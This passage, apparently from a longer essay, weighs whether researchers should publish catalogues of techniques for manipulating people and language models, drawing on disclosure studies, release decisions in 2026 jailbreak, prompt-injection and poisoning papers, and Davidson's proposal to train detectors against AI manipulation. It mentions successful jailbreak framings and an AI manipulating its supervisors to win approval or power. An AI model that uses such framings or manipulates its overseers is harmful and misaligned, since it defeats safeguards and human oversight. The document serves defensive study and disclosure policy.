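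Researchers who publish such material often argue that attackers already have it. *Blind Compliance* (2026) compares a jailbreak with coercive control, a pattern of domination in abusive relationships, and reproduces the jailbreak's text because the analysis depends on its wording. The paper argues that jailbreaks already circulate freely among their makers but few others have studied them, so publication was more likely to help security researchers than to spread the attack. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how public posts influence AI search engines, makes a similar case for releasing its measurements. It argues that manipulators can already buy the know-how from companies, and that defenders need the numbers to decide what to fix first. Both arguments are plausible, but they are predictions, and neither is based on measurements of what attackers did after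 publication.

### What a list adds

An example in the guide to the Cognitive Attack Taxonomy is in tension with the guide's argument that wrongdoers will learn the techniques anyway. In the 2000s, self-styled pick-up artists used internet message boards to compare ways of getting dates. According to the guide, their techniques were not particularly new, and it mattered more that members shared successes and failures and built a glossary of precisely named techniques. If that is right, organising known techniques can be enough to make attackers more effective, and a catalogue does organise them. But the guide gives no figures on whether the pick-up artists actually did better, and a published list lacks the feedback that they gave one another.

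An attacker can also find approaches in a catalogue that they would not have thought of. A fraudster with one reliable story has little reason to learn another until that one fails, but an AI system can try every entry with almost no effort. The measured gain from trying many entries is small so far. In the AutoPI tests on AI assistants, using the catalogue achieved little more than reworking a single template. Canham demonstrated a system aimed at people but did not report success rates.

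### When disclosure favours defence

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to weigh these arguments. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after OpenAI held back its GPT-2 text generator in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the delay, borrowing from computer security, argued that attackers would build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy was poor protection. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that this reasoning often holds for software flaws, and ask which features of software make it hold.

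How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Highly capable attackers would have found it themselves, and the least capable can't apply it, so publication most helps those in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two. A scam compound is above that zone for most catalogued techniques. Someone who can't write a convincing message in the victim's language used to be below it.

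AI assistance probably changes which attackers benefit from a published catalogue. Less capable attackers can benefit because a model can apply entries they couldn't apply themselves. Some others no longer need the catalogue because a model can supply the technique without it. For well-known techniques, the second effect may well be larger because they appear many times in models' training data.

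On the defender's side, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether defenders already knew of the problem, how many people will work on it after disclosure, whether an effective solution exists, and how much it costs to spread. These factors favor disclosing software flaws, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw, and automatic updates carry it to users. Flaws in locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, but publishing such findings was normal in the researcher's field, computer security.

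The table applies the questions about solutions to software, models and people.

| | Flaw in a program | Weakness in a language model | Human disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available remedy | A patch, which usually removes the flaw | Retraining, which usually only lowers the success rate | A check outside the person's judgement, such as calling back |
| Who has to act | The vendor | The developer of a hosted model, or everyone who runs an open-weight one | Every organisation and household |
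| Side effects | Usually few | Sometimes a less useful model | Delay, and distrust of honest messages |

Human dispositions are hard to change partly because they are useful. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which nobody would want to give up. The workplace phishing trials showed that training does little to change such habits.

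The more dependable protections for people, such as calling back on a known number or requiring a second proof of identity, work even if nobody knows which technique the attacker used, so a detailed catalogue adds little to them. Shevlane and Dafoe make the same point about nuclear weapons, where a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker. Language model developers can do more with the details because they can train on every listed kind of attack. The largest developers already run automated attacks and would find many of the weaknesses anyway, so smaller companies and independent testers probably benefit most.

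Someone who finds a new jailbreak for a hosted model can warn the developer and publish after the fix, as researchers commonly do with software flaws. But when a technique exploits a common human weakness, such as over the phone, there is no equivalent of the developer to fix it before publication.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the popular argument that publishing is justified because somebody else has published something similar or soon will. If every researcher reasoned that way, each paper would look harmless, but the literature as a whole could still do damage. They recommend asking what decision one would want "rolled out across the whole field". This rule weakens the case for publishing a new table of success rates on the ground that other tables exist. It does not refute the argument in *Blind Compliance*, which is about what attackers already share among themselves, and Shevlane and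 Dafoe do take that into account. The rule makes little practical difference for Cialdini's principles, which would remain widely known whatever researchers did.

They tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. This conclusion covers only security and leaves out other benefits of openness, such as outside scrutiny of the companies. The framework also doesn't assign weights to its questions, so two people could answer them all the same way and still disagree about whether to publish.

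### Attacks before and after disclosure

No known study measures misuse of a manipulation catalogue, for instance by checking whether attacks became more common after one was published. The closest evidence is about software flaws, where researchers can count attacks.

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on flaws that were still secret. They used traffic from 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate users, which made attacks easy to identify. They matched nine samples of this traffic, taken from November 2002 to December 2003 and each lasting five to seven days, against 328 randomly chosen flaws.

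Publishing a software flaw raised attacks on it by an average of 0.74 per computer per day. Releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public lowered them by 0.48. Patching a secret flaw, which also reveals it, raised attacks by 0.25, but that increase was not statistically significant. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch and 16 days after if there was one, which suggests that attackers study patches to find the flaws.

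These estimates are fragile. The 0.74 comes entirely from three of the eight comparisons between samples, none of which is significant on its own. In a regression on the same data, the estimated effect of publication was 0.11 attacks a day, and patches for public flaws were associated with slightly more attacks. In another model, which allowed for the time since disclosure, patching a known flaw was again associated with fewer attacks. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. Arora and colleagues also note that honeypots record attempts rather than damage, and miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

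Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws disclosed to everyone at once with flaws disclosed through limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks start earlier and spread to more targets, but it did not change their total volume. The effect was greater when many flaws became public around the same time, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overstretched defenders.

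*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises a study by Bilge and Dumitraş, who identified 18 flaws that attackers had used in secret. They found that the volume of attacks rose after disclosure by a factor of as much as 100,000. These flaws are not typical, because attackers had already shown that they were worth exploiting. Most flaws attract much less interest. Another study summarised in the same paper found public attack code for 3,164 of 75,807 recorded flaws, or about 4%.

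Disclosing more software flaws does not always lead to more attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding such flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that the firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to those of Chinese firms without access. Yet attackers targeted about 6.5 of the flaws disclosed each month within three months, the same number as before, and a comparison with other large non-Chinese firms showed no significant change. The data are too sparse to rule out a moderate rise, but they do rule out a doubling. In the same comparison, the number of flaws with public attack code grew roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most promising flaws.

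Together, these studies suggest that disclosure can speed up attacks and direct them at particular weaknesses, but that a longer public list does not by itself mean more attacks. These findings apply well to a newly published jailbreak for a hosted model, because it is specific and new to most attackers, and one company can fix it.

The comparison with software disclosure applies less well to the rest of a catalogue. A software disclosure reveals a fact that few people knew, while an entry on false authority reveals almost nothing new, so any jump in attacks should be smaller. But Mosk's firms kept fixing reported flaws as quickly as before, and people have no equivalent fix, so any advantage a catalogue did give attackers against people could last much longer.

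Researchers could test this with archives of phishing emails or jailbreak attempts. They would label each attack by technique and check whether a technique became more common after a catalogue described it, using techniques not yet in any catalogue for comparison. Rare techniques would be the most informative, because criminals were using common ones, such as claiming false authority, long before anyone catalogued them.

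### Searching for techniques that nobody knows yet

A catalogue could also include techniques that no con artist has used. In *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation?* (2022), the AI researcher Tom Davidson proposes deliberately searching for them. He worries that a future AI system might manipulate its human supervisors with methods they have never seen, either to win approval for bad work or to gain power.

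1. In a secure environment, developers train a "persuader" model to convince people of various statements. The developers know which statements are true, and the persuader may manipulate people if that works.
2. An "analyser" model studies the conversations and describes the techniques in terms that people can understand.
3. Developers train limited "detector" models to recognise those techniques.
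4. The persuader tries again on people who have a detector to help them, so it has to find something new. The cycle continues until it stops doing so.

Developers would then deploy the detectors but not the persuader. The detectors could flag manipulation in a chatbot's messages, and other models could get less reward for manipulation during training. Developers would repeat the process for each new generation of models. Davidson's simplest suggestion for finding techniques is to ask a model for them, but the main hope is to train the most capable models to persuade and watch what they do.

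Testing techniques on both true and false statements lets researchers sort them without first agreeing on what counts as manipulation. Davidson calls a technique symmetric if it persuades people of falsehoods almost as well as of truths, and asymmetric if it works much better for truths. An emotional story would be symmetric if it raised agreement by 20 percentage points whether or not the statement was true. A step-by-step proof would be asymmetric if it raised agreement by 30 points for true statements and 5 for false ones. The distinction roughly matches the line between manipulation and rational persuasion, but testing for it requires statements already known to be true or false. One reader objected that the method could miss tricks specific to philosophical questions, where there is no agreed list of truths to test against.

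Davidson lists other weaknesses. A model may use a technique in deployment that never came up in testing. A detector that looks for techniques in the text would miss manipulation by omission, as when a chatbot undermines a group by never saying anything good about it. Davidson does not expect the approach to work on superintelligent systems, and warns that someone could leak a powerful technique before the defences were ready.

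Another reader replied that the plan would be dangerous even without a leak, because success would itself put the techniques in human hands. The reader could think of many people who should not have them, including criminals, autocrats and advertising executives, and hardly anyone who should. The reader was also unsure how to train the public to resist a technique without revealing it, and whether resisting would be easier to learn than using it. The reader compared the plan to gain-of-function research, in which virologists make a virus more dangerous to study it. The reader suggested recording how difficult the techniques had been to find, then destroying everything else.

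Davidson's design answers part of this objection, since a detector can protect people who have never read a description of the technique. But an attacker with access to the detector could practise against it. Shevlane and Dafoe report a case of this kind with Grover, a model built to generate fake news for research. When its makers filtered its articles through a detection system, the articles that got through were harder to detect. The second step of Davidson's plan creates another difficulty, because people can check the detectors' work only if they understand the techniques, and people can often use a technique they understand.

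Whether to destroy a finding should depend largely on how hard it was to produce. If one company's model found the technique with modest effort, other models will probably find it too, and destroying the result would leave everyone unprepared. If the search was enormous and no defence is expected soon, defenders lose little when the finding is destroyed, and attackers may go years without the technique. The note about difficulty that the reader wanted to keep is therefore the most useful part of the record. It would need revising as models improve, because they may soon make the same search easy.

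The same reader suggested that people have probably evolved some resistance to anything a human-level deceiver could try, because they have been deceiving one another for as long as they have had complex language. If so, a spectacularly effective technique would require superhuman ability, and an ordinary criminal could not use it unaided. This is conjecture, and the success of ordinary scams shows that the resistance is far from complete. The argument also doesn't apply to criminals who have a capable AI system to help them.

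Programs such as OpenAI's GPT-Red already search for new attacks on models. In the Gemini experiments on people, the researchers looked only for cues they had chosen in advance, so the results provide little evidence about whether powerful undiscovered techniques exist.

The case for publishing is much stronger for old techniques than for new ones. Con artists already know the old ones, and textbooks and language models already contain them, so suppressing their names would deprive defenders of a shared vocabulary and barely hinder attackers. A new way of manipulating people is probably unknown to most attackers and has no defence, and in Shevlane and Dafoe's framework that combination weighs heavily against publication. Some discoveries fall in between, such as GPT-Red's forged reasoning, which was a new attack but fitted an existing PIAtlas entry. Researchers can test such a discovery against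 the current defences for the old technique. Publishing it adds little risk if those defences stop it, but if they fail, the researchers should treat it as new.

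## Who should have access

Most researchers who find a way to manipulate people or models publish some parts of it, restrict others to approved applicants, and explain the choice in a short ethics statement. These statements show how the field handles access in practice, although they give only the researchers' side.

### What researchers release and withhold

Six papers from 2026 about particular attacks show how much the choices vary. *What the Model Cannot See* describes how to tamper with a model so that it overlooks certain text. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* covers prompt injections that do nothing until a trigger appears, and *GitInject* covers injections against AI tools that help test and release software. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* and *ADVERSA* are about jailbreaks. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* is about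 a weakness in Mamba, an alternative to the usual design of language models.

The table compares their decisions with those of the people behind the larger catalogues and studies.

| Work | Published | Withheld or restricted | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | The list of 40 persuasion techniques | Jailbreak data, for reviewed applicants only; the rewriting model | To stop people rewriting harmful requests easily |
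| Cognitive Attack Taxonomy | The whole wiki | Nothing stated | Wrongdoers will learn the techniques anyway, and the public can prepare |
| Damianakis and Psounis, PIAtlas | The catalogue, 444,498 attack texts and all labels | No attacker model trained or released | The texts were already public |
| Damianakis and Psounis, AutoPI | The attack program, its prompts and the attacks it wrote | Nothing stated | Others can reproduce and re-score the results |
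| Akbulut and colleagues | Materials for repeating the study | Data, which they aim to release | To help others measure manipulation |
| *What the Model Cannot See* | The method, detectors and generators of training data | Tampered models, for approved researchers only | Anyone could use the models as they are |
| *Defusing Explosive Prompts* | Overall success rates | Attack data and generator, until vendors have had time to respond | To let vendors fix their products first |
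| *GitInject* | The attack program with working attacks | Nothing, once the disclosure period had ended | Vendors had already had a chance to respond |
| *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* | Attack features and prompt templates | Nothing stated | Defenders need to see which patterns get past filters |
| *ADVERSA* | General strategies | Exact prompts and two of the test goals | Exact wording would help attackers more than research |
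| *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* | The benchmark and code | Nothing stated | Determined attackers could find the weakness themselves |

Everyone in the table is willing to describe techniques in general terms. They disagree about who should have access to working attacks, and the reasons they give don't always match what they did.

Zeng and colleagues write that it is crucial to share their findings "in full", but they make researchers apply for the jailbreak data and do not release the rewriting model. CHATS Lab, the group behind the project, says on its website that it also withholds the related code. Zeng and colleagues thought mass misuse unlikely because most people find persuasion difficult. That argument was fair in 2024, when ordinary models often refused to do the rewriting, but it is weaker now that AutoPI has produced attacks using an open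 model with no special training. The paper also shows how to format the training examples and says the team used 120 to 230 of them, so a skilled reader could rebuild much of what was withheld. The restriction mainly stops people with little skill or patience, which was its stated purpose.

To limit dual use, Damianakis and Psounis said they would not train or release an attacker model on their PIAtlas collection. A month later they released AutoPI. This doesn't technically break their promise, because AutoPI directs an existing model and needs no training. But it does the same job as an attacker model, and Damianakis and Psounis say that connecting it to a new benchmark takes only a small adapter. Their promise also doesn't stop others from training an attacker on the PIAtlas collection, which their licence allows.

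There was a good scientific reason to release the attacks that AutoPI generated. Companies change and retire their hosted models, so outsiders can check old results only if they have the attack texts. Re-scoring the texts doesn't require AutoPI itself, which is more useful to an attacker because the texts target simulated inboxes and bank accounts. But other teams need AutoPI to test new models, so withholding it would have hurt defenders too.

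King writes that Google DeepMind is publishing "all materials necessary to run human participant studies" with the same method. The paper by Akbulut and colleagues includes the arguments on the cards, the petitions, the descriptions of the funds and supplements, the survey questions, the definitions of the eight cues and the personas for simulated users. The chat platform is also public, but Akbulut and colleagues say only that they aim to release the data. Another team can therefore repeat the study on a different model, but needs the original conversations to check how the labelling model counted the cues.

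These materials would be little help to an attacker, since most of them are ordinary arguments about subjects such as railways and school taxes. Repeating the study exactly would also require the instructions telling Gemini to manipulate people. Those would help an attacker only slightly, because they seldom made the model significantly more persuasive.

### What a catalogue may list

The rules for what goes into an open catalogue also affect how much it helps attackers. MITRE draws ATT&CK largely from public reports of real intrusions, so most entries describe something attackers have already done. DISARM, a framework for describing disinformation attacks, is also public. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy also includes theoretical attacks that nobody has demonstrated.

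The theoretical entries in an open catalogue are the most likely to give attackers a new idea. The taxonomy's guide acknowledges that some people oppose spreading "dark knowledge" (knowledge of how to do evil) and calls for an open debate. Its argument that wrongdoers will learn the techniques anyway is strong for the scams in the index but much weaker for attacks that exist only as ideas.

A rule like ATT&CK's would reduce that risk but would also delay warnings, since an attack qualifies only after someone has suffered it. Maintainers could instead treat untested entries differently depending on the target. They could publish an attack on a hosted model once the developer has had time to respond, but hold back a way of manipulating people until someone has seen it in use or found a defence.

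### The case for open access

Vetting requirements exclude many of the people who need the material. A hospital's two-person security team or an unpaid tester may have no research record to show a reviewer. The requirements can also restrict defensive tools. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* offers both its attack generator and its detector to vetted researchers on request, so a small company that wanted only the detector would have to apply as a researcher.

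Such a company might reply that it doesn't need raw attacks, because it can't retrain a model and would rather buy a product with the protection built in. Its supplier could apply for access instead. This is reasonable for most customers, but it leaves them dependent on the supplier's own account of how safe the product is. Giving access only to suppliers would prevent independent testers from checking that account.

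Restrictions can also hinder defensive work by accident. When Damianakis and Psounis used Claude Opus 5.5 to label successful attacks, the provider's safety filter blocked 384 of 7,455 calls, so they had to exclude 119 texts. On the main test, the exclusions removed 10% of PIMiner's successful scenarios and 5% of Climbing the Hill's, but almost none of AutoPI's. The filter may therefore have made the attacks from PIMiner and Climbing the Hill look slightly less varied than they were.

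Shared names make results comparable, which is a stronger reason to publish definitions than to publish attacks. A catalogue can define a claim of authority without including a message that has fooled someone. Definitions alone leave some cases unclear. In the AutoPI study, three runs of the labelling model all classed one text as a plain command but put it under two different sub-techniques. Examples help settle such cases, and they can be harmless, like the quit-smoking appeals that Zeng and colleagues use.

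Using harmless examples in a taxonomy does more to prevent misuse against people than against models. A fraudster who reads an argument for quitting smoking still has to invent a believable story for the victim. But an attacker with a working prompt-injection template may only need to replace the harmless request with a harmful one. A catalogue of attacks on models can therefore reveal most of an attack even if the requests in it are harmless.

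Openness also lets outsiders find mistakes. Damianakis and Psounis published their labels and the source of every text, so readers can calculate how much one repetitive benchmark affects their averages. That benchmark accounts for most of the apparent gap in social engineering between benchmarks and live attackers, which nobody outside the team could have discovered from the averages alone.

But any catalogue, open or closed, needs someone with the time and authority to correct the mistakes people find. The Cognitive Attack Taxonomy has been public since 2024, and its index still contains stray and misspelt pages. A closed catalogue with a paid editor could be more accurate than a neglected wiki, though outsiders would find that hard to check.

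The best argument for openness is that it would help outsiders judge how thoroughly AI companies test their systems. Damianakis and Psounis point out that nobody can compare coverage between systems that use private lists, such as Google DeepMind's. A company could truthfully say it had tested hundreds of strategies, and an outsider would not know whether these were hundreds of different mechanisms or one mechanism worded in hundreds of ways.

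Companies could publish their categories of techniques, the number of attempts in each and the results, while keeping the attack texts secret for future tests. Publishing the texts could make it easier to train a model to pass, and a model trained to resist ten known messages may be no safer. This is a weak reason to hide the names of the techniques, because training a model to resist every kind of false authority does make it safer. An independent auditor could check a sample of the texts in private.

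### The case for restriction

Defenders need time to prepare a fix. If a developer and its attackers learn of a jailbreak on the same day, the developer has to write and test the fix while attacks are under way. Attackers can start with a single working prompt, but the developer also has to make sure the fix doesn't cause the model to refuse ordinary requests.

Waiting is also risky, because attackers may already know about the weakness. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* argues that secrecy would leave developers and users unaware of threats that determined attackers could discover. This argument is persuasive for a weakness in a model's basic design, because a company choosing between models can avoid the affected design at once, even if no fix exists. But the company needs to know only that the weakness exists and how serious it is, so the argument does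 not by itself justify releasing attack code on the first day.

A second argument for restriction is that most of the help attackers get comes from worked examples and tools. *ADVERSA* names the framings that succeeded, such as presenting a request as academic work, but withholds the exact prompts on the grounds that they could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. Withholding them is sensible if effective wording is hard to find, but it protects less if an attacker's own model can produce equally good wording from the general description.

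*What the Model Cannot See* makes the opposite argument. According to the paper, reproducing its attack takes little more than one idea and access to a fine-tuning service, while detecting it depends on careful calibration and technical details that are easy to miss. If that is right, secrecy hurts defenders more than attackers, because only defenders need the paper.

The researchers themselves judged how easy their attack was, and they had an interest in publishing it. Someone could test their judgment by giving a competent outsider only the general idea and measuring how long it took to reproduce the attack. Success within an afternoon would support open release, while continued failure after a month would support restricting access. The test would provide a rough measurement of uplift, which is now a guess, and would require fewer resources than most of the experiments these papers report.

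The third argument is that nobody can patch people the way they patch software, so a publication that teaches criminals a better way to frighten pensioners could help them for decades. One reply is that criminals already know the techniques. That is true of familiar techniques but not new ones, and even a familiar technique may work much better when criminals have a tested script for it.

The public also gains less from detailed examples than supporters of openness tend to assume. Phishing training did little in the UC San Diego Health trial, and calling back on a known number protects people whichever technique the caller used. A security team may need realistic examples for its own tests, but that only justifies sharing them with the team.

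### Open definitions with gated examples

The most common compromise is to publish the definitions and require people to apply for access to the examples. This gives everyone a shared vocabulary and keeps the most usable material away from casual attackers.

Researchers usually decide who gets access to their own work. *ADVERSA* tells applicants to write to the author, and *What the Model Cannot See* requires approval for each request. Zeng and colleagues restrict the details of their fine-tuning to "certified researchers", but it is not obvious who would certify a jailbreak researcher. A reviewer without clear criteria will probably rely on familiar signs such as a university email address, which favours well-connected applicants and could let in a fraudster with a stolen university account.

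Reviewing applications is unpaid work that may continue for years after the project ends. If the researcher changes jobs and stops answering, even people who should have access to the examples can't get them. A university library or a professional body could take over, publish its criteria and offer appeals. That would be fairer, but it would cost money and still require a judgement about each applicant.

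More approved users also mean a greater chance of a leak. Suppose each user independently has a 1% chance of leaking the material in a given year, whether on purpose or through a hacked computer. The chance of at least one leak that year is:

- with 10 users, 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%
- with 100 users, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The 1% is invented, and real risks would vary between users. But the calculation shows that a gate that admits hundreds of people is unlikely to keep a secret for long, so it suits material that loses its value quickly, such as a jailbreak that a developer is about to fix.

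Attackers may not need a leak if they can rebuild the restricted part of a release from the public part. *What the Model Cannot See* restricts its tampered models but openly releases the programs that generate their training data. Someone with the skill to fine-tune a model could probably use those programs to make a similar one. Restricting the models still denies attackers a finished product, but it can't keep the capability from them.

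Some researchers try to limit how their work is used only by stating its purpose. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* says that its benchmark and code are intended only for defensive research, but it releases the code under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Such a statement may guide honest users, though it won't stop criminals, who would ignore a stricter licence too.

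### Waiting for a fix

Delaying publication keeps material from everyone for a limited period, so no one is permanently excluded. It works best when one company, or a few, can fix the problem.

*GitInject* follows this pattern closely. The researchers gave GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google full details and suggested countermeasures, waited for the agreed period to end, and then released working attacks. Flaws may still be unfixed when such a period ends. In their ethics statement, the researchers say only that the companies had the opportunity to respond. Releasing attacks before a fix may expose users, but without a deadline a company could postpone the fix indefinitely.

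*Defusing Explosive Prompts* withholds its data and generator until every affected vendor has been notified and has had a standard period to respond. Under the plan, vetted researchers will then receive a generator of attack templates, without ready-made attacks on the named products. This is one of the most cautious plans in the table, but outsiders cannot check the reported success rates during the delay because the paper gives only overall figures.

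Other researchers publish sooner. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* reports that its researchers notified OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January 2026. The paper includes attack features and templates, although disclosure was still under way when they submitted it. The researchers say defenders need to see how the attack combines features to get past filters. But they could have given the four companies that information privately, so their reason mainly supports early access for other defenders, and a short delay would have served those defenders almost as well.

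*ADVERSA* took the opposite approach by withholding its prompts and not notifying the companies. The paper explains that the jailbreaks used widely known framings and revealed no new technical vulnerability. These decisions are somewhat inconsistent, because if the exact prompts would help attackers enough to justify withholding them, they would probably also help the companies whose models failed. Sending them privately would have taken little effort and carried hardly any risk.

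Delaying publication does little to protect open-weight models, since nobody can patch all the copies already in use. Researchers could still warn the developer and the largest companies that run the model, then wait long enough for them to add filters. Everyone else may get their first warning from the publication.

People who report weaknesses also need protection. Many AI companies' terms forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a tester who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to breaking them. The *GitInject* team limited its exposure by attacking only temporary projects it had created, with its own accounts and at its own expense. It also avoided experiments meant to degrade a shared service.

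That conduct would be a reasonable basis for legal protection. A company could promise in writing not to sue or ban testers who stay within such limits, report what they find and wait an agreed period before publishing. The limits would have to allow for attacks that testers can't study entirely on their own accounts, such as one that spreads from one user's assistant to another's. The same jailbreak often affects several companies' models, but one company's promise wouldn't bind the others. Common terms across the industry would save testers from working out their legal position with each company.

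### Vetted membership and sharing among laboratories

In a membership scheme, an organisation checks applicants once and then gives them access to a whole collection. Banking and other industries already share information about cyberattacks through such groups. The scheme saves members from applying separately for each paper and researchers from reviewing applicants they don't know. The organisation can also record who downloaded what, which makes leaks easier to trace and may discourage them.

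The organisation's rules would strongly affect who gets access. High fees would exclude charities and unpaid testers, and a requirement for references would favour people who already know a member. If AI companies paid for the scheme, they might be reluctant to admit their critics. A fair scheme would need free places, published reasons for refusals and some board members from outside the industry. It would still be a valuable target, because one stolen account could expose the whole collection.

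The narrowest arrangement is sharing among AI companies. King says that Google DeepMind will continue to share its findings on manipulation and refine its work with feedback from academics and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers. Sharing a new jailbreak of hosted models within such a group makes good sense because a few companies can protect a large share of users, and having few recipients keeps the risk of a leak low.

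AI companies that share red-teaming results with each other are also competitors, and each decides what to disclose. A company may hesitate to tell its rivals that its model is easy to manipulate, or may describe the weakness too vaguely to be useful. Sharing among companies can speed up fixes, but it can't support a public claim that a model is safe, because outsiders can't see what was left out. To support that claim, the companies would have to publish their results by technique or let an independent body examine them.

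### Techniques that work on people

None of these arrangements fits human targets neatly, because the people who need protection can't all join a scheme and no single company can fix the problem. This hardly matters for familiar techniques, where open definitions with invented examples are enough. Deciding who should have access is harder when a method works unusually well and criminals don't yet know it.

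If criminals could use a method over the telephone, researchers would do better to tell banks, telephone companies and email providers than AI laboratories, because these companies can delay a suspicious payment or block a call. Many of them would not need the whole method. A bank that learned only that a new technique makes victims pay quickly could introduce a waiting period for large transfers to new accounts. Researchers could give the full details to the few people who design and test the defence, and publish advice for customers that leaves out the script.

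The few people who know the details would still need someone to check their work. A small panel that included independent psychologists, fraud investigators and a consumer representative could review the evidence and decide when to widen access. The panel should widen it if criminals start to use the method, because secrecy would then protect nobody and the public would need a specific warning. It should also review its decision as language models improve.

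The evidence on people published so far does not call for such precautions. Akbulut and colleagues found links between particular cues and changes of belief. A manipulator could use these links as advice, but they may not be causal, and propagandists have long used the cues that seemed to work. Publishing the result helps other researchers design a better experiment. If they found a script that reliably made people act against their own interests, they could still publish the size of the effect and withhold the script.
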